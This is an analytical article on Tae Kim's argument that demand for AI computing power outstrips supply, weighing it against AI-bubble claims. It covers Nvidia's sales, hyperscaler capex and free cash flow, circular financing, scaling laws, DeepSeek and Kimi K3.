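# Tae Kim on demand for AI computing power, big-tech spending and the AI bubble debate

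## Who Tae Kim is and what the bubble debate is about

Tae Kim is a technology journalist who wrote a business history of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. He has recommended Nvidia's shares since 2023, and he disagrees with those who call the spending on AI a bubble. Who is right matters for the wider US economy. According to International Intrigue's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the US stock market, and their AI construction accounted for roughly a third of US economic growth.

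### Kim's career and incentives

Kim has a history degree from Brown University. He began as a management consultant and worked as an analyst at a fund of funds and a technology hedge fund before turning to journalism. He edited at Yahoo Finance and covered shares and markets for CNBC. Roush (2018) reported in *Barron's hires CNBC's Kim as a reporter* that he was joining Barron's, an American weekly for investors, that October. He later spent two years as a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion before returning to Barron's, Talking Biz News reported. His book *The Nvidia Way* came out in December 2024. Roush (2026) reported in *Kim departs Barron's to write Nvidia Substack* that he left Barron's again in February 2026 to start a newsletter called Key Context and work on another book.

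Kim's readers own shares or might buy them. On the newsletter's introductory page, *About Tae*, he calls the AI buildout "the biggest investment theme of our lifetime" and says he writes to help readers profit from it. Paying subscribers get one to three posts a week, five to ten calls a year for or against particular shares, and a chat room shared with professional investors. He promotes subscriptions partly by pointing to his earlier successful stock picks, and many of the testimonials he prints come from readers who made money on them. In the launch announcement, *Tae's New Substack Launches TODAY*, he described himself as "fully independent". He has no employer, but his income now comes directly from subscribers, and a newsletter about AI shares is presumably easier to sell while those shares are rising. He also has a strong reason to be right, because subscribers who lose money on his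 advice will leave.

Kim depends on executives too. His publisher says that *The Nvidia Way* (2024) draws on more than a hundred interviews, including some with Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026, and with senior managers then at the company. Kim also lists interviews with the chief executives of AMD, Dell, Arm, Super Micro and CoreWeave, all of which sell AI hardware, chip designs or computing capacity. These executives know early what customers are ordering, but they also gain when investors believe that orders will keep coming. A reporter who wants more interviews has some reason to go easy on them. The Claremont Review of Books compared *The Nvidia Way* with Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine*, another book on Huang. Its reviewer found Kim clearer on how Huang managed the company, but Witt much more willing to ask how Huang's work might affect society.

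Kim's access has not stopped him from writing critically. He points to a warning he gave about Nvidia's rising inventories in 2022, before the shares fell by half, and when Huang resigned over his personal conduct Kim wrote of his "hubris and carelessness". Kim also says that he owns no individual US technology stocks, no funds tied to a single company and no stakes in private technology startups, though he may hold diversified funds that contain technology shares. That policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but as worded it does not mention foreign chip makers, and it cannot remove the incentives of the subscription business. Claims about demand that chip executives make to Kim still need support from someone who is not selling chips.

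### How the money flows

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers by running the model over huge quantities of data, and inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Both need compute, meaning the computing work itself and the chips that supply it. A company pays for training before it has anything to sell, hoping for a better model, while the cost of inference rises with every question users ask.

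Most of those chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia first built for video games. An ordinary processor works through a problem one step after another, while a GPU splits it into thousands of small steps and does them at once. The work of training and running AI models splits up well in this way. The Claremont reviewer describes a demonstration of the difference that Huang commissioned from the television program *MythBusters* in 2008. A paintball machine representing the ordinary processor fired one ball at a time and took about a minute and a half to paint a smiling face. The machine representing the GPU fired all its balls together and painted the Mona Lisa in 80 milliseconds.

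Money enters the chain when people pay for chatbot subscriptions or firms pay for their programmers to use a model. It goes to an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which spends much of it, together with money from investors, on renting compute. AI companies rent mainly from hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers at the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Hyperscalers also keep a lot of capacity for their own products. Smaller firms that specialize in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Both hyperscalers and neoclouds buy their chips mostly from Nvidia. Azhar (2026) put Nvidia's share of the market at 85% in *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom*.

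Morningstar's *Nvidia dominance continues* reported that Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, of which $75.2 billion, or 92%, came from data centers. Revenue the next quarter was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, according to Axios' *What we learned from Nvidia's big day* (2026).

Nvidia's revenue is its customers' capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) collected the plans for 2025 from press reports: $100 billion for data centers at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft and $75 billion at Google. Early in 2026 Amazon projected spending of $200 billion, a figure in one of the last headlines on Kim's Barron's author page, *Tae Kim*.

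To see whether a company can afford this, investors look at free cash flow, which is the cash its operations bring in minus its capex. Suppose operations bring in $150 billion in a year and the company spends $100 billion on data centers. It has $50 billion left for dividends, debt or savings. If it doubles its capex the next year and operations bring in the same amount, free cash flow is minus $50 billion, and the company must borrow, sell shares or draw on its reserves. Its reported profit will be higher than its free cash flow, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years the company expects to use it.

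So Nvidia gets its money soon, while its customers earn theirs back over years, if at all. Nvidia's sales reflect how much compute the buyers expect to need, and only indirectly what the people at the start of the chain are willing to pay. The AI companies' revenue is a more direct measure of that, and it is heavily concentrated. Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up*, by the AI critic Ed Zitron, cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI alone supplied 70% or more of Microsoft's AI revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. OpenAI contributed $24.1 billion. Microsoft's total capex since the start of 2022 was $261.3 billion, some of it unrelated to AI.

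### Three claims under one word

People who say "AI bubble" may be making any of three claims, and they often slide between them.

One view is that share prices are too high. On this view, investors may lose money even if AI sells very well, because they have already paid for more growth than the companies can deliver. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) that November reported that analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by 57%, yet its shares had fallen by more than 7% in a week. The fear was that share prices already reflected the whole boom. Huang had said a month earlier that he did not believe there was a bubble, though as head of Nvidia he would be expected to say so either way.

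Another claim is that companies are building more data centers than customers will pay for. The usual precedent is the fiber-optic cable of the late 1990s. Telecom companies spent over $100 billion on laying it across the United States, as IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) recounts, because they expected internet traffic to explode. They built far too much, and Global Crossing and WorldCom were among the giants that fell. The internet was as useful as its enthusiasts had said. But a builder with debts needs customers before the debts come due, and it is no help to him that they arrive ten years later. Nor do healthy profits at the top of an industry rule this out. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote in November 2025 that "highly profitable" companies such as Microsoft, Intel, Dell and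 Cisco had led the market at the turn of the century. In the excerpt that the news aggregator invest24 carries, he blames "catastrophically overbuilt supply" and a lack of demand. (Burry is also a paying subscriber to Key Context, by Kim's account, and has praised his book.)

Brookings proposes six indicators for watching a possible bubble: the level of investment, the time it takes to finish data centers, the rate at which people adopt AI, its price, competition among suppliers, and public trust. Most of them bear on overbuilding, and they can conflict. Fierce competition makes AI cheaper, which may speed adoption, but it also reduces the revenue from each sale, which the builders need as well as wider use.

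The remaining claim concerns financing. In *NVIDIA Earnings*, the economist DeLong (2026) asked of the $96 billion quarter whether Nvidia is "meeting demand, or manufacturing it". Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which rents compute from the cloud company Oracle, which buys chips from Nvidia. International Intrigue gives this as the simplest case of circular financing. Tully (2025) described Nvidia as "shaping demand for its own chips" by helping to fund buyers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave, and Azhar notes that it has also given financial guarantees to neoclouds. When a lender hesitates to lend a young neocloud money for chips, Nvidia promises to cover some of the loss if the neocloud cannot pay. The lender then agrees, and Nvidia makes a sale. If the neocloud can't rent out its machines, Nvidia loses a customer and owes the lender money at the same time, probably during a slump that has also hit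 its other customers.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Shares can be overpriced even when every data center is full. A glut need not cause a debt crisis if it develops at companies rich enough to absorb it. A neocloud with real customers can fail because its loans come due at a bad time. AI can be useful in all of these cases, so even good evidence that people find it useful does not settle the debate.

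### Kim's position and the list of past scares

Kim thinks demand for computing power exceeds supply and that the buildout will go on for years. He therefore expects Nvidia's shares to rise over time if its growth stays strong, with sharp falls along the way that he thinks investors should sit through. He summarized his case in *Nvidia Is the Most Valuable Company Ever*, his Barron's newsletter of July 9, 2025, the day Nvidia became the first company to pass $4 trillion in market value.

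Most of that newsletter lists things that had frightened investors over the previous two years. In 2024 they expected a pause in sales because they thought customers who had just bought Nvidia's Hopper chips would wait for the next generation, Blackwell. Kim answers that Blackwell sales followed Hopper sales without a pause. Investors worried that Amazon and Microsoft would cut their AI budgets, but the large technology companies repeatedly raised them. Investors also worried about rival chips, but Google had had its own since 2015 and Amazon since 2019, and Nvidia still got most of the business. US export controls stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Kim says cost the company more than $10 billion in revenue for the year, but Nvidia still grew. The last scare came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap models suggested that AI might need fewer chips. Kim replies that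 newer kinds of model need far more.

Nvidia's shares had fallen by 40% at one point in 2025 alone. Kim writes that they "eventually hit new heights" after each fall, and he argues for patience.

The list is good evidence against the particular predictions on it, but much weaker evidence about the next scare. Anyone who sold in 2024 because they expected Nvidia's sales to pause between chip generations made a mistake. Kim's reason for saying so is that sales never paused, which is a fact about the business and not just the share price.

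Kim compiled it when the share price was at a record high. Any share at its highest price ever has recovered from every earlier fall, and that was also true of the leading technology shares on the day they peaked in 2000. A company about to decline for good can have the same history of surviving scares as one with ten more years of growth ahead. The new highs are an especially poor answer to someone who thinks the shares are overpriced, because the high price is what they dispute.

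The scares also differ in kind. Only the expected pause, the budget cuts and DeepSeek were about demand, and Nvidia's recovery from those three gives Kim's argument some support. Rival chips threaten Nvidia's market share even in a sound boom, and export controls are political. None of the five scares involved borrowed money or customers whom Nvidia itself finances, so Nvidia's recoveries are very weak evidence that the financing would last. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since grown from $44.1 billion when Kim wrote to $96.2 billion a year later, and users must eventually pay enough to justify the larger figure. Demand might not be strong enough for that, even if it was enough for the spending in 2025.

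Kim did not claim that the pattern would always hold. He told readers to expect more falls, perhaps even "an actual product transition issue", and promised to tell them if his advice to hold changed. In a March 2026 interview with the technology talk show TBPN, he still thought the fears were overblown, though the conversation also covered a possible future glut.

The next big shock, which Kim had not listed, came on November 12, 2026, when Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned. Within days the company's market value was down nearly 40% since October, according to Thompson (2026) in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* Thompson's own answer to that question was no. Karpf (2026), in *Is this what the final days of the dotcom boom felt like?*, thought that the "AI finance bubble" might finally have burst. Patience (2026), in *No Leather Jacket Required*, reported that the neoclouds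 Nvidia had helped to finance were finding it harder to raise money, a kind of trouble that the 2025 list also leaves out.

Kim responded on the day of the resignation in *Jensen Huang Resigns. Who Should Replace Him to Keep Nvidia Successful?* (2026). People were citing his book as evidence that Nvidia would be lost without Huang. Kim wrote that his views had changed since the book, because the company had enough talent to thrive under the right successor. The timing makes it hard to tell whether he had reconsidered carefully or the change was merely convenient. His view of demand was the same as before: it was "overwhelming" and would not disappear because Huang had left. At $160 a share, close to ten times the profit forecast for the coming year, he called Nvidia "extremely undervalued" even if growth fell well short of the forecasts. He may be right, but the shares are cheap by that measure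 only if customers keep buying.

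## His argument from how AI models use computing power

Kim expects demand for chips to keep growing, partly because companies have had to use more computing power to train better models, and newer kinds of model also use more for each request.

### Training and the scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's error measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the error fell along a smooth curve as they added compute. People now call such a relation a scaling law:

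error = k ÷ compute^α

Here k is a constant and α is a small number, which Kaplan's group put at about 0.05. To cut the error by 10%, a company must multiply its compute by a factor r where r^0.05 = 1 ÷ 0.9, so r is (1 ÷ 0.9)^20, or about 8. Cutting the error by another 10% requires another factor of eight, so the two steps together take nearly 70 times the original compute. Doubling the compute lowers the error by only about 3%.

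This curve is good for chip sellers as long as their customers keep buying more computing power to reduce error. The formula gives the computing power needed to reach a lower error, but not how valuable that improvement would be. A 10% cut in error might let a model write working programs, or users might hardly notice it. Better methods also reduce k, so a company can reach the same error with fewer chips.

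By the end of 2024 the climb seemed to have stalled. In January 2025 Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* said the trend toward ever-larger models had stalled, while AI companies moved their effort to a later stage of training. In that stage, a model that has already learned to predict text is trained on problems with known answers, which strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the same week that 99.9% of compute had until then gone into the earlier stage, pre-training.

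In a December 2025 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Tae Kim on Nvidia's culture, the TPU threat* (2025), Kim argued that pre-training still yielded large gains and that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus had shown this. He thought OpenAI had focused too much on its reasoning models, o1 and o3, and was now returning to pre-training. If he was right, AI companies would have to pay for pre-training and reasoning training at once. But his two examples support him only loosely, because outsiders can't tell how much of a model's improvement came from more compute and how much from better data or methods.

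### Reasoning models, agents and AI that improves AI

Kim nonetheless called reasoning the biggest boost to demand for compute in 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it must compute every token of them. Researchers have found that such models answer better when they can use more tokens for "thinking". Nvidia counts this as a separate scaling law, alongside those for the two stages of training, in a statement quoted in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025).

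By March 2026 Kim had moved on to coding agents. In TBPN's *Why I Think Nvidia Is Perfectly Positioned In The AI Race* (2026), he said they were making demand for inference explode, and he expected agents to spread from programming to all kinds of office work. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent might read some files, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try again. At each step, the model has to take account of everything that came before. In its study of whether compute will run short, the research group Epoch AI models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For agents it assumes 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input, with the same 1,000 of output. These figures are assumptions, but they show how one user can need several times as much computing without asking for a longer answer.

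Agents also need ordinary processors, or CPUs. The model runs on GPUs, but when it calls for a web search or a database query, a CPU does that work and keeps the steps in order. Kim cited the chief executive of Arm, who spoke of AI systems with four times as many CPU cores (the units that carry out instructions) as the previous year's. Arm designs CPUs, so its chief executive has the same reason for optimism as Nvidia's. Data centers also can't spend the same money on both CPUs and GPUs. Nvidia sells CPUs too, but this part of the argument supports data center spending in general more than Nvidia's share of that spending.

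The last source of demand on Kim's list is AI that improves AI, or recursive self-improvement (RSI). In TBPN's *RSI Is Closer Than People Think, Per Tae Kim* (2026), on July 29, he said it might come within three to nine months, or by the end of April 2027. He said that "if RSI actually happens" in that time, it would use an enormous amount of compute. His evidence was public hints from people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI researchers who liked his posts about it. They know far more than he does about what their models can do, but they also work for companies that sell AI, and liking a post doesn't commit them to anything.

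A company with a few hundred researchers can run only the experiments they have time to design. If AI models design the experiments, the company can run as many as its chips allow, which is why self-improving AI might need so many chips. But some of that research will be about using fewer chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, says in its launch post for Kimi K3 on Kimi's website (2026) that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that control how a GPU carries out a calculation. Better kernels let each chip do more work. Kim assumes that AI companies will use any computing power they save for more research. That is plausible while they are racing each other, but the technology doesn't require it.

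### The DeepSeek scare

Investors had faced the same question in January 2025, when a cheap Chinese model led many of them to believe that AI would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model using 2.8 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. On January 20 it released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day.

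In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the $5.6 million with estimates of $79 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek also charged only $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors reasoned that if a company could train and run a leading model for so little, the forecasts for chip sales were too high, and so were the spending plans based on them. Taboga adds that most of the evidence for this efficiency came from DeepSeek itself and that later analyses questioned it. Not everyone accepts that DeepSeek caused the fall. Understanding AI suggested that traders had heard early about tariffs on Taiwanese chips, since R1 had already been out for a week.

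Barron's, where Kim then worked, responded the same afternoon with *DeepSeek Sparked a Market Panic. Here Are the Facts.* (2025). The article circulates without a byline, so it is unclear whether Kim wrote it. It pointed out that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run and left out earlier research, test runs, salaries and chip purchases, so it made no sense to compare the figure with the American companies' total spending. Meta had just announced capex of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year, and Barron's expected the others to keep spending too.

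That was a good answer on training, but it did not cover inference, where R1's low price was public. The article acknowledged that DeepSeek had raised new questions about how much capacity inference would need. Kim's own reply, in his Barron's newsletter that July, was that newer kinds of model need far more chips. R1 was itself a reasoning model, and he later said it had "created a ton of demand" instead of the glut that people feared.

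This reply usually comes with the claim that a reasoning model needs "100 times more compute" than one that doesn't reason. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave that figure in an interview, which News Minimalist summarizes in *DeepSeek's AI model needs significantly more computing power*. It is a poor basis for a forecast because it is a round number given in an interview by someone who was selling the chips.

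### When cheaper computing raises demand

Whether Kim or the frightened investors had the better argument depends on three quantities:

demand for inference compute = requests × tokens per request × compute per token

Suppose a new design cuts the compute per token to a tenth. If reasoning makes each answer 20 times as long, demand for compute doubles, because 20 ÷ 10 = 2. If answers become only five times as long, demand falls by half. Huang's factor of 100 would outweigh almost any saving.

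The effect on demand depends on the average across all requests, and many questions need no reasoning. If one request in ten goes to a reasoning model and uses 20 times as many tokens, while the other nine stay the same, the average request uses 2.9 times as many tokens. With compute per token at a tenth of its earlier level, demand then falls to 29% of what it was. The number of requests would have to rise to about three and a half times its earlier level to make up the loss.

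It may well do so, because cheaper tokens attract more use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it in total. It happens only if use grows by a larger factor than efficiency does. Understanding AI expected it to happen with AI, because computing had become vastly cheaper over 60 years while Intel and Nvidia grew. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought the paradox was overstated but still closer to the truth than talk of a glut. The firm reported that DeepSeek's models had already affected the price of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

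So Kim's argument needs evidence of how much people use AI, and Taboga has some. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, handled about 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week by July 2026. This growth of about 109 times combines changes in the number of requests and the tokens per request, so total demand for compute on OpenRouter would have shrunk only if compute per token had fallen by more than 99%. The growth extended beyond cheap models. Use of the four leading American companies' closed models (those whose parameters the company keeps to itself) grew nearly 40 times, even though their share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

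This is the best support for Kim in the debate about efficiency, but it has weaknesses. OpenRouter is one marketplace, popular with developers who compare providers, and some of its growth must come from customers who used to buy elsewhere. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute. An agent sends the model much the same history at every step, and the server can store and reuse its earlier work on that history. Moonshot says that over 90% of the input in coding work on its service is reused in this way, and it charges $0.30 per million tokens for that input instead of the usual $3. At 90%, the average price of input is $0.57 per million tokens, less than a fifth of the full rate. If compute falls roughly as much as the price, a hundredfold rise in tokens means a far smaller rise in the need for chips.

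The formula also leaves out training, for which companies buy chips before they have any users. Nvidia's rising revenue since R1 is therefore not enough to show that people's use of AI made up for the savings.

### How much compute Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and many people saw it as a second DeepSeek. Kim agreed, and thought investors were repeating the mistake they had made with DeepSeek. "This is not a tiny efficient model," he told TBPN. He said that because it had 2.8 trillion parameters, it would take "a ton of compute to serve".

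The number is accurate but unsuitable for this purpose. K3, like R1, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its network consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an older model, Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. Mixtral needs enough memory for all 47 billion, since the router might pick any expert next, but only about as much compute as a 13-billion-parameter model.

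K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. According to Moonshot's own paper, *Kimi K3* (2026), this activates 104 billion parameters per token, just under 4% of the 2.8 trillion total. Estimating the compute from the total would give a figure about 27 times too high.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
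| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

A model's total size does affect how much memory it needs. Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters at four bits (half a byte) each, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that K3 doesn't fit on one of Nvidia's DGX B200 servers and needs newer systems with more memory, which Nvidia also sells. Kim also mentioned Moonshot's advice to run K3 on 64 or more linked chips, but Moonshot recommends this because a large group of chips runs the model more efficiently. A group that size can serve many users at once, so the number 64 is a poor measure of the compute used for one answer.

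Even so, Kim's conclusion holds up better than his reasoning. K3's 104 billion active parameters are nearly three times R1's, and more than three times the 32 billion that *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports for the previous model. Moonshot says that its new design turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did, but it evidently did not use that gain to make a model cheaper to run. Taboga reports that K3 also produced about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Running those tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $640 with Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker model from Elon Musk's xAI.

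K3's effect on total demand depends on what its users would have run instead. The same tests cost 29% less on K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% less than on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Customers who switch from either model may therefore need less compute for the same work, though prices also include each seller's profit. Customers who couldn't afford any model before add to demand.

K3 is a weaker test of Kim's argument than R1 was, because it was never especially cheap. Investors seem to have noticed the difference. Taboga finds that Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% around K3's release, while rival Chinese AI companies lost the most, with Zhipu down 35%. Other news, including the war with Iran, also moved chip shares that week, but the pattern is consistent with investors worrying more about a new competitor among AI companies than about a collapse in demand for chips.

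## His evidence from company accounts and insiders, and the sceptics' replies

Token counts are only indirect evidence of how many chips companies will buy. For more direct evidence, Kim relies on company accounts and industry insiders.

### Orders and growth rates

Nvidia sells GPUs and the switches and cables that connect them. In late 2025 its networking sales were up 162% on a year earlier. Kim treated this as an early sign of GPU sales because data centers typically buy networking equipment about six months before they install GPUs, according to TBPN Digest's summary of his December interview. He expected demand for Nvidia's Blackwell chips to be "bonkers" over the next two or three quarters.

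The indicator makes sense, since companies generally wire up a data center only if they plan to fill it. But it gives the size of the coming rise only if each GPU needs as much networking as before, and that was changing. Nvidia's customers were moving from servers with 8 GPUs to the NVL72, which links 72 GPUs with 5,000 cables. If networking per GPU had risen by half, a 162% increase in networking would mean only 75% more GPUs. The cables inside an NVL72 also presumably arrive with the GPUs rather than six months earlier.

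Kim also follows capex guidance, the spending forecasts that companies give investors. In the same interview he pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft had raised capex in every quarter of 2025, and that companies had leased more data center capacity in the September quarter than in all of 2024. In July 2026 he told TBPN that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was growing 40% a year and Google's was growing 80%.

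Orders and leases, like Nvidia's sales, reflect what the buyers intend more than what final customers will pay. A hyperscaler may buy chips because customers are waiting for them, or because it fears that a rival will have more. Kim argues that companies must adopt AI before their rivals use it to take their revenue. That suggests they will keep buying, but if every competitor buys for that reason, they may all end up with no more revenue than before. Cloud growth is closer to final demand because customers are paying to rent computing power, though those customers may be AI companies spending their investors' money.

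Nvidia's accounts can also mislead people about who is buying. In December 2025 Kim found it striking that Nvidia's growth had sped up from 56% to 62% despite the restrictions on sales to China. The following May the short seller Culper Research, which profits if Nvidia's shares fall, alleged that 20% or more of Nvidia's sales in its 2026 fiscal year had gone through China. Zitron (2026), in *The NVIDIA Bubble*, puts that at over $43 billion. He also cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $12 billion for illegal sales through one network of companies between March 2024 and June 2025. If even half of the sales Culper alleges took place, Nvidia's growth still depended partly on China, and some of the demand relied on a route that the US government could close.

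### What insiders told him

In March 2026 Kim told TBPN that he had spoken to "dozens of engineers" at Meta, Google and Nvidia and that all of them saw shortages of compute. Engineers at Meta and Google are more reliable sources than chip executives because they aren't trying to sell him anything. But engineers nearly always want more chips when their employer is paying for them.

Other reporting supports what they told him. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* described a "massive shift" from talk of a bubble the previous year to a shortage. According to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, the rent for Nvidia's H100 had risen by about 30% since November, as customers who couldn't get newer chips settled for older ones.

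In April, Kim published an exclusive, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, about a memo that OpenAI sent its investors on a Wednesday under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". That Wednesday was April 8, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported on April 9 that the memo had gone out that week. OpenAI measured its compute by the electricity it can draw, giving 0.6 gigawatts in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and a planned 30 by 2030. It estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Quartz (2026) gives the same 2025 figures for both companies.

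Kim concluded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been right to bet heavily on computing power and that Anthropic would probably suffer for its caution. But OpenAI's memo was a pitch from a company that needed its investors to believe in its spending, and its figures for Anthropic were a competitor's guesses. Kim's article contains better evidence of demand in what customers were paying Anthropic. Its run-rate revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a year, had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion. This growth doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's argument, because Anthropic had less compute and still more than tripled its pace of sales in little more than three months. But Anthropic evidently wanted more compute too. By September it had made deals for $517 billion of it, according to The Information, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s $517B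 vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*.

In June, Kim asked two managers at the neocloud CoreWeave whether demand was letting up (*An Interview with CoreWeave Executives*, 2026). Nick Robbins, whose job includes investor relations, said demand "finds new ways to intensify seemingly every day". Brannin McBee, a co-founder, said that more than 98% of CoreWeave's revenue came from contracts, so the company didn't have to guess what customers wanted. Its main constraint was a lack of buildings with power.

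A signed contract is stronger evidence of demand than a manager's enthusiasm, but its value depends on the customer's ability to pay. CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia itself. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $2.6 billion, with another $104.2 billion under contract. Despite this demand, CoreWeave lost $626 million that quarter and paid $640 million in interest, about a quarter of its revenue.

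Most of Kim's sources benefit if people believe there is a shortage. A real shortage also distorts orders, because customers who expect to receive half of what they order may order twice as much, or place the same order with several suppliers. They cancel the extra orders once supply catches up. When TBPN's hosts asked Kim in July about companies hoarding compute, he replied that customers of the memory maker SK Hynix wanted five to six times what it could supply. But padded orders would produce the same figure.

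Buyers have overcommitted before. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the neocloud Nebius, said at a panel held by The Information that during the GPU shortage of 2022 startups signed "crazy three- and four-year deals" without knowing whether they would survive that long. Fortune (2025) reported that rents for that generation's Hopper chips had fallen sharply by March 2025. Kim has seen how overcommitting can hurt a supplier. He warned about Nvidia's inventories in 2022, after the company had ordered too many gaming GPUs during the pandemic, as Stratechery's *Nvidia In the Valley* recounts.

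### 1994 or 1999

In October 2025 Kim argued that the AI market resembled 1994, when the commercial internet was just beginning, more than 1999, the year before the dot-com crash. He thought that big technology companies had reasonable valuations and low debt, and that several major AI products would arrive in the coming year. TBPN's hosts replied that the early part of a bubble also looks sound, according to TBPN Digest's *Tae Kim argues AI is underhyped* (2025). Amazon went public in May 1997, almost three years before the crash. One host knew of a founder who had sold a company for about $100 million in cash in 1998.

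For an investor, how far along the boom is matters more than whether it is called a bubble. The Nasdaq index ended 1994 at about 750, passed 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,100 in 2002. Someone who bought at the end of 1994 and held through the crash was still ahead, while someone who bought at the end of 1999 had lost more than 70%. If the comparison with 1994 is right, Kim's advice to sit through falls could work even if a bubble follows. But nobody could know in October 2025 how long the boom would last, and low debt would last only as long as companies did not spend more than they brought in.

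### Whether the buyers can afford it

By mid-2026 the largest buyers were close to that point. Epoch AI compared the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generate with their capex, and found that their combined free cash flow would fall to zero or below if capex kept growing on trend. In July a TBPN host told Kim that free cash flow could recover only if capex grew more slowly. Kim called that "a static view". He said that cloud revenue growing by 40% to 80% a year would supply more cash to invest, and that the data centers under construction might pay off within 12 to 18 months.

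A hypothetical firm generates 50 in operating cash this year and spends 60 on capex. Its operating cash grows by 40% a year.

| Year | Operating cash | Capex, growing 20% | Free cash flow | Capex, growing 60% | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 60 | −10 | 60 | −10 |
| 1 | 70 | 72 | −2 | 96 | −26 |
| 2 | 98 | 86 | 12 | 154 | −56 |
| 3 | 137 | 104 | 33 | 246 | −109 |

If capex grows by 20%, Kim is right, and the firm is in surplus by the second year. If it grows by 60%, the firm must find about 190 from savings, lenders or shareholders over the three years, even though its business has nearly tripled. Whether fast revenue growth can cover capex therefore also depends on how fast capex grows.

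The real growth rates were worse than those in the example. Kim quoted figures only for the companies' cloud units. According to Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026), total revenue at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025, while their capex grew by 60%. Tech Jack Solutions reports Epoch's growth rates as 23% a year for operating cash and 70% for capex. At those rates, the example firm would have a deficit of 202 in the third year.

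The companies can fix this by slowing their spending, but that would also slow Nvidia's growth. Kim seems to expect both the fix and continued fast growth at Nvidia. In the same interview, he said Huang had implied that Nvidia had enough supply to double its revenue every year, and he complained that investors were ignoring this. If the invented firm doubled its capex every year, it would spend 480 in the third year but have only 137 in operating cash. Nvidia could keep doubling its sales for long only if it found many new buyers or its customers borrowed enormous sums.

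A deficit is not always dangerous for a rich company. Amazon was heading for negative free cash flow of more than $12 billion in 2026, but in *The great AI wealth transfer* (2026), Axios expected it to end the year with over $100 billion in cash. Axios was more worried that the hyperscalers would all cut back at once, which could cause a downturn even if each cut was prudent for the company making it.

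### Two customers and $435 billion

Nvidia intends to sell more than a trillion dollars' worth of Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. Ed Zitron estimates in *The Economic Case for an AI Bubble* that justifying those sales would require $435 billion a year of demand for compute. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, he put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute spending for 2026 at $100 billion, less than a quarter of that, and said they had raised over $200 billion to pay for it.

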